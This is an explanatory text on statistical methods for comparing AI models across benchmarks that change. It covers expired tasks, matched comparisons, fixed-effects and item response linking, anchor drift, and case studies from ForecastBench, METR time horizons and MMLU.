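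In Werewolf, eight players with secret roles try to identify or hide the "werewolves". A model's win rate depends partly on its role and teammates, so the team used a different method and estimated each model's skill in each role from about 31,000 games. The leaderboard in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* lists the overall result as an "Equilibrium Rating".

Setting the weakest model's rating to 0 becomes a problem when the pool changes. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe how Game Arena's ten-game leaderboard grew from 23 to 39 models. They fit all the games together, give each type of game equal weight, and hold the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant. On this scale, GPT-5.5 fell by 27 points, from 311 to 284. If they had kept the weakest model at 0, it would have fallen by 105 points, because the new weakest model is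 much stronger than the old one.

Game Arena enters a model with a new scaffold as a new submission. Eight models received an upgraded scaffold between the two releases, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. The ratings of the 15 unchanged models shifted by −27 to +19 points, and only 2 of the 105 pairs of these models switched order in the ranking.

GPT-5.5's fall is too large to be sampling noise, since the 95% intervals for its two ratings don't overlap. Its new opponents are a likely cause, because a single rating can't fully describe a model whose strength differs between games and opponents. The choice of matches also affects ratings. To save money, Game Arena's scheduler requests fewer games between two models once the better one is known with more than 95% confidence. When Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing and re-entering each model, the top three finished 61 to 71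 points below their original ratings. Their strengths had not changed, but the simulated scheduler had given them a larger share of close matches.

Game Arena's games, such as chess and poker, have stable rules, so these results don't show how the system would cope with a patch. The scheduler would probably need a reset, because results from before the patch would keep its confidence high and it would request few of the replays needed to find out what had changed. Holding the average of the 15 models constant would also hide any decline they all shared.

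*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) uses a fixed set of opponents. Each language model has one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft, and the program then faces nine strong programs written by people and three simple ones. The September 2026 version set the best human-written program's score to 100 and the weakest simple program's score to 0. Unlike the average rating in a pool, the average score against fixed opponents can rise when every model improves. But the models can practise against these opponents during the hour, and *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) found that practice against the seven strongest best predicted a model's score. Some of a model's success may therefore come from tuning its program to beat those particular opponents.

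The October version replaced the shared scaffold with each company's own, raised most models' reasoning effort and changed the score to a plain win rate, so its scores aren't directly comparable with September's. However, the players are programs that McPheeters can store, so September's programs could play October's even after the companies had retired the models that wrote them.

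## Correcting for tasks that expire or are replaced

The tasks on a live benchmark expire, unlike stored StarCraft programs. Testers delete or replace them, which changes an agent's score even when the agent itself hasn't changed.

Deleting expired tasks can raise an agent's score even if the agent is no better and the remaining tasks are no easier. Suppose a benchmark has 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. An agent solves 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, or 62 out of 100, for a score of 62%. Then 20 of the hard tasks expire and the testers delete them. If the agent still solves the same share of each kind, it solves 56 easy tasks and 2 hard ones out of 80, and its score rises by 10.5 points to 72.5%.

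The size of this deletion bias depends on which tasks disappear. If 14 easy and 6 hard tasks had expired instead, the score would have stayed at 62%. Hard tasks may well be more likely to expire, since long ones pass through more pages that can change. Testers may also be quicker to call a task impossible if agents keep failing it, which is one worry about the tasks that developers dropped from WebVoyager. Counting the 20 expired tasks as failures would also distort the score, lowering it from 62% to 58%.

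### Matched comparison

The simplest remedy is to compare agents only on tasks that were valid on both dates. Suppose a new agent solves 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, which gives it 67/80, or about 84%, on July's 80 tasks. The testers rescore the old agent's January run on the same 80 tasks and get 72.5%, so the gain is about 11 points. Using the old agent's published score of 62% instead would have put the gain at about 22 points.

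Testers can compare an agent tested in January with one tested in July by using only the tasks that were available both times. They need the old agent's result on each of those tasks, which many leaderboards don't publish. The tasks must also be as hard in July as they were in January. If they aren't, the testers have to rerun the old agent.

Even a perfect matched comparison measures progress only on the surviving tasks. The new agent would have scored 75% on the original 100 tasks, a gain of 13 points. The matched gain is smaller because the new agent improved most on hard tasks, and most of those are gone.

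Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, provides a real example from ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems estimate the chances of future events. Murphy's own agent answered questions from two rounds, in October and November 2025, but xAI's Grok 4.20 had entered only the first. These are their scores on questions from prediction markets, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering "50%" earns 50:

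| | October questions | November questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's agent | 81.3 | 86.7 | 83.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.5 | not entered | 79.5 |

Murphy's agent led Grok by 4.3 points overall. But its score was more than 5 points higher on the November questions, which Grok never attempted. On the questions both attempted, Murphy calculates a lead of 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant.

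### Chaining

After enough replacements, the first and last task lists may share no tasks. Testers can then chain matched comparisons, much as statisticians chain price indices when old products disappear. Suppose agent B beats agent A by 12 points on the tasks that January's and April's lists share, and agent C beats agent B by 5 points on the tasks that April's and July's lists share. The chained estimate of C's lead over A is 17 points.

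Each agent in the middle of the chain needs results on both sets of shared tasks. A lead on one set also has to hold on the other, as with gains added up over successive test windows. If B already solved 95% of the tasks that April and July share, C could beat it by at most 5 points on them, however good C was, and the 17 points would understate C's lead.

If hard tasks expire first in every period, and new agents improve mainly on hard tasks, each link will understate progress.

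### Importance weighting

Weighting tries to recover the score on the original mix of tasks. Each surviving task gets a weight equal to its kind's share of the old list divided by its share of the new one:

easy: 70% / 87.5% = 0.8

hard: 30% / 12.5% = 2.4

The old agent's weighted score is then

(56 × 0.8 + 2 × 2.4) / 80 = 49.6 / 80 = 62%

as it was before the deletion. The same weights give the new agent 75%, so they also recover its full gain of 13 points.

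Weighting makes the score noisier, because ten hard tasks now represent thirty. If the old agent attempts each task once and the runs are independent, the standard error rises from 4.0 points on the original list to 5.1 on the weighted one. If only two hard tasks were left, the standard error would be 9.1.

To calculate the weights, testers need to know the kind of each task on both lists. They should sort tasks by a measure such as the number of steps a person needs, not by the results they are trying to correct. At least one task of each kind must also remain. If all 30 hard tasks had expired, their weight would be 30% divided by zero. Testers could then tell from the new agent's 90% on easy tasks only that it would have scored between 63% and 93% on the original list, depending on how many of the expired tasks it could have solved.

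The surviving tasks must also be typical of their kind. Suppose the old agent had solved 40% of the ten hard tasks that survived and 10% of the twenty that expired, still 20% overall. Weighting would then give it 68% instead of 62%. Testers can check for this by applying the weights to the old agent's January results on the surviving tasks and comparing the result with its known score of 62%.

Weighting can't correct for changes in the tasks themselves either. If a redesign cuts the old agent's success on easy tasks from 80% to 70%, its weighted score in July will be 55%. In concept-drift terms, the weights restore the mix of tasks, P(x), but a redesign changes which actions complete each task, P(y | x).

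### The two-way fixed-effects model

With many agents and partly overlapping task lists, testers can fit all the results at once. The two-way fixed-effects model treats each score as a sum:

score of agent i on task j = a_i + d_j + error

Here a_i is the agent's ability and d_j is the task's difficulty, with lower values for harder tasks. As with Elo ratings, the data can't determine the scale's zero point, so the testers set one agent's ability to 0. They then choose the other values to minimize the sum of the squared errors.

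Suppose testers run agent A in January, B in April and C in July on three equally large groups of tasks. Group P expires after January, and group R replaces it:

| | P | Q | R | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 70% | 50% | – | 60% |
| **B** | – | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| **C** | – | 71% | 45% | 58% |

A has the highest average, but only because it attempted the easiest tasks. On Q, the only group that all three attempted, B beats A by 10 points and C beats B by 11. On R, C beats B by 15. No set of abilities can reproduce both of C's leads over B exactly, so the model can only approximate them.

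With A's ability set to 0, the best fit gives B an ability of 9 and C an ability of 22. The values for P, Q and R are 70, 50 and 22. The model therefore predicts 9 + 50 = 59% for B on Q, where B scored 60%. It is off by one point on each of the four results for B and C, and it matches A's results exactly. C's estimated lead over B is 13 points, halfway between 11 and 15.

The model also predicts the scores for the missing cells. C would score 22 + 70 = 92% on P and 72% on Q, for an expected average of 82% on January's full list, compared with A's 60%.

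If C had not attempted Q, the calculation would be a simple chain, and C's lead over A would be 10 + 15 = 25 points. Including C's result on Q lowers the estimate to 22, and the testers can get some idea of the error from the disagreement between Q and R. They could not do this with a simple chain, which always fits perfectly because it has no spare results to check against.

Shared tasks must link all the agents, either directly or through other agents. If B were missing and C had been tested only on R, there would be no way to compare A with C. The model also assumes that a task's difficulty changes every agent's score by the same number of percentage points, and that this effect stays the same over time. It can predict scores above 100%, as can other corrections in percentage points. Item response models avoid this by using the odds of success.

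### How ForecastBench adjusts for new questions

Forecasting benchmarks must eventually replace every task, because a question is useless once its answer is known. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench issues 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that half are "dataset questions" generated from sources such as economic statistics. One asks whether the Philippines will have more riots over a given month than its recent average. The other half are "market questions" from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for instance whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

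The benchmark uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

At first, people and models answered the same questions, so the organisers could compare their average Brier scores directly. That stopped working once newer models answered different questions. Murphy found that the difficulty of the questions accounts for 62% of the variation in performance, so a weaker model can easily look better than a stronger one just because it happened to get easier questions.

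The organisers now subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For dataset questions, they estimate it with a two-way fixed-effects model. For market questions on the main "Tournament" leaderboard, they use the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the market price implies a 70% chance of an event and the event happens, the market's score is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% gets 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, and one who said 60% gets 0.16 − 0.09 = +0.07.

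In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The published scores add an average difficulty back in, so they aren't negative. But the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. The model and the superforecasters had no questions in common, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

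The extrapolation works like the chain from A to C. If GPT-4, with an adjusted score of 0.131, were the only link, the superforecasters would have beaten it by 0.050 on the 2024 questions and GPT-4.5 would have beaten it by 0.030 on later ones. That would put the superforecasters 0.020 ahead of GPT-4.5. In practice, many AI models serve as links, and the fixed-effects model combines them.

A model makes a poor link between rounds if its ability changes, and forecasting models get worse with age. A model without access to news falls further behind current events every month, and its worsening forecasts could make the fixed-effects model overestimate the difficulty of later questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, notes that models are dropped from the difficulty estimation a year after their training data ends. This avoids most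 of the problem, but comparisons over long periods then need more links. Every model in the July 2024 round must have been dropped by July 2025, so comparing the superforecasters with a 2026 model takes at least two links.

On market questions, the market price serves as the reference agent, but its accuracy isn't held fixed. If traders became more accurate, perhaps by using AI, a forecaster of constant skill would appear to get worse.

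The organisers tested their method on simulated forecasters whose true skill they knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. On real forecasts, Dominus found that the market adjustment doesn't treat easy and hard questions quite alike. When the market's error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's error rises by only about 0.07, so subtracting the full 0.10 gives too good a score to forecasters who happened to get hard questions.

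This could have biased the comparison with superforecasters, whose result rests on just 57 resolved market questions. Dominus used importance weighting to estimate what the superforecasters would have scored on the mix of questions the AI systems faced. The adjustment changed their score negligibly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

### Models that copy the market

ForecastBench shows Tournament entrants the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. The model repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

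Copying the market price is a sensible way to get a good score, but it hides progress because a model that does this gets roughly the market's score regardless of how well it can reason. GPT-4.5 was still first on market questions in October 2025, although newer models had joined the leaderboard. The best models' Brier scores on these questions were improving by 0.015 a year, compared with 0.036 on a separate "Baseline" leaderboard, where models see no prices and have no tools.

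That leaderboard is the organisers' main answer to the problem, but they told Dominus that they plan to retire it. Bastani and colleagues also point out that models with web search could find the prices for themselves. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the institute for leaving copying out of its July 2026 announcement about AI and superforecasters. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute.)

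Dominus proposes drawing a line on the leaderboard at the score an entrant would get by submitting the market price it was shown. In August 2026 that score was 70.9 on the 0 to 100 scale for market questions, and 204 of the 273 entries were at or below it. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and the best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

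Ordinary language models score much higher when they are given the price. The organisers run their own models on the same questions with and without it, and Dominus found a median score of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually against the market. 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to "the price they were shown", which is a little unfair because the test used the price on the due date, ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Cassi and the superforecasters would each have done significantly better than the market if theirs had been the only test, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

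A high correlation with the market doesn't prove that a model copied it, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with an accurate market. It is more useful to measure how much information a forecast adds to the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) estimates this for 25 ForecastBench rounds. Leading models added near zero information, and the amount did not grow with model size. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models.

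### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's broader complaint is that AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, adds that the superforecasters had too little time for so many questions and did not work in teams, although teamwork usually makes them more accurate. The types of dataset question were also new to them, while AI developers have since had two years to study the templates.

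No adjustment for difficulty can fix these problems. The fixed-effects model estimates how the people who took part in 2024 would have done on later questions under the same conditions, but it can't estimate how well a team with more time would do. However, the comparison also favours the humans because, as a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out, it sets a single AI model against the median of a group of superforecasters, which cancels out many individual errors.

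Unresolved questions bias scores in much the same way as deleted ones. Short-term questions resolve first, so early scores leave out most of the long-term ones. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions. By April, three of them had fallen behind as more questions resolved. The organisers wait 50 days before adding a model to the main leaderboards, which reduces this problem but can't remove it for questions that take years to resolve.

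The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, warns in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the extrapolation from the baseline "grows less reliable over time". It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions that ask for more than a yes-or-no probability. If AI systems and superforecasters answer the same questions in that round, a matched comparison can replace the extrapolation. It would measure the gap under 2026 conditions, but not how the AI systems would have done in July 2024.

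### Did parity arrive on time?

The organisers predicted when AI would catch up by fitting a straight line to the scores of the best models. In March 2026, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index, the 0 to 100 scale used above:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Changing the scale moved the predicted date by two months, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other:

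| Prediction made | Scale | Predicted date of parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

In July 2026, the institute announced that several systems had "likely reached parity". That was four months before the date predicted in October and eight to ten months before the dates predicted in March. The announcement fell within all three intervals, but these were so wide that they included almost any date in 2026 or 2027. Kučinskas and colleagues note that the intervals cover only the uncertainty in fitting the line, not the possibility that progress would speed up or slow down.

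The evidence for parity was that the differences were not statistically significant. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A non-significant difference can also result from too little data, and the last three systems could easily have been somewhat worse than the superforecasters.

In March, superforecasters led the best specialised AI systems by 70.6 to 67.9. By about mid-September, the gap had almost closed. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people.

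The superforecasters made no new forecasts, so these figures don't show that they got worse. Dominus explains how a score on the market questions can fall anyway. To produce a Brier Index, the organisers add the average difficulty of all resolved market questions back to each adjusted score. That average rose by 37% between April and August. The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, but their published market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6. An unchanged AI system's score would have fallen too, so the rise in the best AI score from 67.9 to 68.8 probably understates how much the systems improved. Plotting a trend from adjusted scores, or from published scores all taken on the same day, avoids this problem.

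The prediction and the result also concern different kinds of system. The October trend line was based on models with a basic prompt and no access to news, while Cassi's system searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Harford puts ordinary language models at just over 61, far below the superforecasters. Alexander (2026) is more optimistic, estimating in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

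Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by having professional forecasters and AI systems, or "bots", answer the same questions in each season of its tournament. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how far a team of the best bots was behind the professionals, in points per question:

| Season | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 |
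| Q2 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

The summer gap was far from significant (p = 0.935), although four professionals individually beat every bot. Each season has a new human baseline, so these results support the claim of near-parity without relying on a chain of comparisons back to 2024. But they don't settle the argument about superforecasters. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment objects that Metaculus's professionals are not superforecasters and that superforecasting is a team process.

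## Linking scores across benchmark versions and counting the error

A revised benchmark can change the tasks, the scoring rules and the statistical analysis at once, which makes its scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Exam boards face a similar problem every year. They can't reuse last year's exam, because candidates may have seen it, and they don't want anyone to lose a university place because this year's exam was harder. They use linking, which puts scores from two versions of a test on one scale.

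*Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) describes the usual designs for linking two versions of a test. If two equally able groups each take one version, any difference in their scores comes from the tests. If the groups may differ in ability, both also answer a shared set of questions, called an anchor test. Without shared questions, exam boards can use other information, such as school grades, but they then have to assume that students with the same grades in the two groups would do equally well on the same test.

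Agents released in January and July are not equally able, so agent testers need anchors or other information to link scores across benchmark versions. They could use scores on a second benchmark, as exam boards use grades, but that benchmark may have changed too. Vařejková and colleagues found in simulations that linking the versions of the second test first reduces the resulting bias.

### The Rasch and two-parameter models

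The simplest item response model is the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both in logits. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one 1 logit above it succeeds 73% of the time.

The two-parameter model adds a slope, a, for each task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With a = 2, an agent 1 logit above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time. A task with a high slope separates weaker agents from stronger ones more sharply. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third parameter for correct guesses on multiple-choice questions. An agent is unlikely to book a flight by guessing, so testers can usually leave that parameter out.

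As with Elo ratings, the zero point is arbitrary. In the two-parameter model, the unit is arbitrary as well, because testers can double all the abilities and difficulties and halve all the slopes. Linking two versions with the Rasch model therefore takes one number, B, and linking them with the two-parameter model takes two:

ability on old scale = A × ability on new scale + B

### A small example

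Suppose a team fits the Rasch model separately to its January and July results, each time setting the average ability of the agents it tested to 0. Five tasks appear in both versions:

| Shared task | Difficulty in January | Difficulty in July | January − July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a product | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0.5 |
| Compare two prices | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Apply a voucher | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
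| Change an address | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Return an item | 1.4 | 2.4 | −1.0 |

Four tasks seem about half a logit easier in July, probably because July's agents were better on average, which moved the zero point up. The last task seems a full logit harder.

The five differences average 0.2, or 0.5 without the last task. A July agent with an ability of 0.8 would therefore be at 1.0 or 1.3 on January's scale. Its success rate on a January task with a difficulty of 0.2 would be 69% or 75%.

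If the difficulties came from the two-parameter model instead, the team could match both their average and their spread across the shared tasks. For the first four tasks, this gives A = 1.03 and B = 0.52, and the agent's ability becomes 1.34.

### Shared tasks or shared agents

On a live website, the choice of anchors can matter more than the linking formula. Linking scores through shared tasks assumes that the tasks stayed equally hard, while linking them through shared agents assumes that the site's changes affected all agents equally.

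If the team in the January and July example used the tasks as anchors, it would conclude that the new agent would also have scored 55% in January, and that the old agent had become less able even though it hadn't changed. If the team used the old agent as the anchor, it would estimate that the new agent would have scored 68% in January, the same result as the earlier logit correction.

Agents have one advantage over people as a link between two tests. A student who sits both may learn from the first or be tired for the second, but a stored agent with no memory between runs starts each test in the same condition. Every model in Li and colleagues' data answered every question, so they use the models to link separately analysed groups of at least 100 questions.

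Testers can also place new tasks on an old scale by running the same agents on both old and new tasks. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, keep a panel of nine language models for this purpose. They use the panel's results on each new test item to set its difficulty, and leave the difficulty of the old items unchanged. Testers who replace expired web tasks could do the same with their reference agents, provided those agents still run.

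Such panels are tiny by the standards of educational testing, where many people answer relatively few questions. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) points out that AI testing often does the opposite, giving tens of thousands of questions to only tens or hundreds of models. Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks and even fewer agents. Repeating each task reduces chance variation in each agent's results, but it can't show how agents outside the panel would have done.

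### When an anchor drifts

Anchor drift occurs when a shared task has itself become easier or harder. In the example, the task of returning an item probably drifted by about 1.5 logits, since it moved 1.0 in one direction while the other shared tasks moved 0.5 in the opposite direction.

The scores alone can't prove this. They would be exactly the same if the return task had stayed the same, July's agents were on average 1.0 logit worse than January's, and the other four tasks had become between 1.4 and 1.6 logits easier. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding questions that work differently for different groups, gives a similar five-question example. Such data show that two questions have changed relative to each other, but not which of them changed. If all the anchors had drifted by the same amount, the comparison would not detect it.

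A change in one task is a simpler explanation than simultaneous changes in four, but a single change to a website, such as a new menu, may affect all four. Testers should therefore look for direct evidence, such as screenshots of the return page from both dates.

They also need enough runs. If a reference agent attempts a task 40 times on each date and succeeds about half the time, the change in its logit has a standard error of about 0.45. A drift of 1.5 logits would be easy to detect, but a drift of 0.5, which would lower the success rate from 50% to 38%, would be hard to distinguish from chance.

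Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe a method for the Duolingo English Test, whose questions change constantly. They first drop anchors whose difficulty estimates are unstable. They then make a provisional link, remove the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, and link again, repeating this for up to five rounds. The final link is robust, so a few badly fitting anchors have little effect on it. It penalises large mismatches roughly in proportion to their size, whereas ordinary least squares penalises them in proportion to the square of their size.

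The median difference is a simple, robust link. In the example it is 0.5, even with the drifted task included. If that task's difference had been −5 instead of −1, the average would have fallen from 0.2 to −0.6, but the median would have stayed at 0.5.

Robust methods work only if most anchors are sound. If three of the five tasks had used the redesigned return page and shown a difference of −1.0, the median would also have been −1.0, and a screening procedure might have discarded the two good anchors. Testers can reduce this risk by spreading anchors over many websites and checking whether the link changes when they leave out each site in turn.

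### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR (2026) gives the formula as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is a slope. This resembles the two-parameter model, but human time supplies the difficulty, and the slope belongs to the agent instead of the task. In principle, two versions of the test need no anchors, because an hour of human work is an hour in both.

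Costa tested whether this holds in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes version 1.1 as using the same method as version 1.0 with more tasks. Costa took the seven systems with results on both versions and fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂(horizon on 1.1) = α + β × log₂(horizon on 1.0)

Here β is the slope of the link, not an agent's. If the new tasks had lengthened every horizon by the same percentage, β would have been 1. It was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

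A constant shift therefore doesn't describe the revision well. If one agent's horizon is 8 times another's on version 1.0, the fitted line puts the ratio at about 12 on version 1.1. A horizon that doubles every 7 months on version 1.0 would double every 5.8 months on version 1.1, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.9 months. A forecaster who used version 1.0 for older agents and version 1.1 for newer ones could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

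Costa's slope is based on only seven systems, and the method treats the version 1.0 horizons as exact, even though METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. Random errors in the old horizons would usually make the slope look too shallow, but many of the same tasks probably count towards both horizons, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. The slope also combines the effect of the new tasks with the effect of any difference in how METR analysed the two versions.

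In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis, which changed the distances between agents' horizons even though the agents' recorded runs stayed the same. Its software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. When METR removed the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

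The choice of tasks had an even larger effect on one model. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, 34 of them public. When METR left out the public tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. On the public tasks, almost all of the difference between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor came from RE-Bench, a set of only five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. A single conversion factor can't describe a change that affects one model so much more than the others.

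### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope depends heavily on the scale:

| Scale for both scores | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit (based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

The change from MMLU to MMLU-Pro looks like a constant shift on the logit scale, but in percentage points the gaps between systems appear to have grown by nearly a third. Scales such as the logit allow for scores crowding near 100%, but they aren't necessarily correct here. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, so it may measure a somewhat different skill.

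The 95% interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so it doesn't establish that the shift is constant. With so few systems, the true slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for the difference to have an 80% chance of being detected. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 shared systems for the MMLU link and 31 for the METR link, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing systems that cover the whole range of old scores could reduce the number needed.

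### Linking 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. They fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations, with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model with a benchmark in place of a task. Models with scores on several benchmarks provide the links, and Ho's team excluded any model with fewer than four. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

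The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When the team repeated the analysis 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale also changed the results little.

Changes in the rate of progress are harder to establish. Ho and colleagues found that the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, just short of the doubling they set as their threshold for an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

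A single capability score also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Adding more coding benchmarks could therefore raise their scores even if the models hadn't changed.

To use this method on live benchmarks, testers would have to enter each environment version as a separate benchmark, because the formula allows only one difficulty per benchmark. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight in the result, so testers would also need to reduce the weight of each version.

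Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI refits all the data together after each update, so a model's value can change slightly even if nobody has retested it. As with ForecastBench's published scores, a trend should use values all taken on the same day.

### How linking errors add up

Each link adds error. If a trend depends on five links, each with a standard error of 2 points and independent of the others, the total has a standard error of

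√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4.5 points

and a 95% margin of about 9 points either way.

Links that share anchors are often not independent. If testers use the same brittle reference agent for every link, each correction may be too large, and the errors will accumulate. If every pair of errors has the correlation ρ, the standard error of n links is

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where s is the standard error of one link. Sharing can also help, because part of the error may cancel. If one reference agent runs in every round, its April result is the end of one link and the start of the next. A lucky April run makes the first link too high and the second too low by the same amount. Only the random errors from the first and last rounds remain in the total.

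| Errors in the five links | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4.5 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 7.7 |
| Identical | 10.0 |
| One reference agent throughout, with each round's result used in both adjoining links | 2.0 |

The last row covers only chance variation in the reference agent's results. It doesn't cover the possibility that the agent is brittle, which repeated runs of that agent can't reveal.

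A link's error also affects every score that testers convert with it. Suppose the scores of ten July agents have independent errors, with a standard error of 3 points each. Their average has a standard error of 0.9 points, but converting it through a link with a standard error of 2 points raises its standard error to 2.2. Testing more July agents would barely reduce this. A regression that treats the ten converted scores as independent will therefore give too narrow a margin of error for the trend.

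Costa found a similar dependence between published results. In the audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative findings came from METR's time horizon programme. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so they aren't 52 independent confirmations of a trend.

### Resampling the whole correction

Testers can estimate the combined effect of these errors with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many randomly resampled versions of the data. The resampling has to include every step:

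1. Draw websites at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Then draw tasks within each website and runs within each task.
2. Use the same drawn websites and tasks for every agent and date on which they appeared.
3. Screen the anchors again, and estimate the link again.
4. Convert the scores, and fit the trend.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the trends.

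Testers who screen the anchors only once ignore the chance that different data would have led them to keep different anchors. Jewsbury and colleagues apply the same principle when they calculate a separate link for each of 200 plausible sets of question difficulties produced by their statistical model, instead of one link from the average difficulties.

The second step matters because a hard set of tasks lowers all agents' scores together. If two agents' scores each have a standard error of 5 points and a correlation of 0.6, the difference between them has a standard error of 4.5 points, not the 7.1 that independent scores would give. METR resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts, but does so separately for each model. This works for the margin of error on one model's horizon, but not on the difference between two models' horizons.

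If the link depends on a panel of reference agents, the team should resample those too. But with only three or four agents, resampling will probably understate how much agents can differ.

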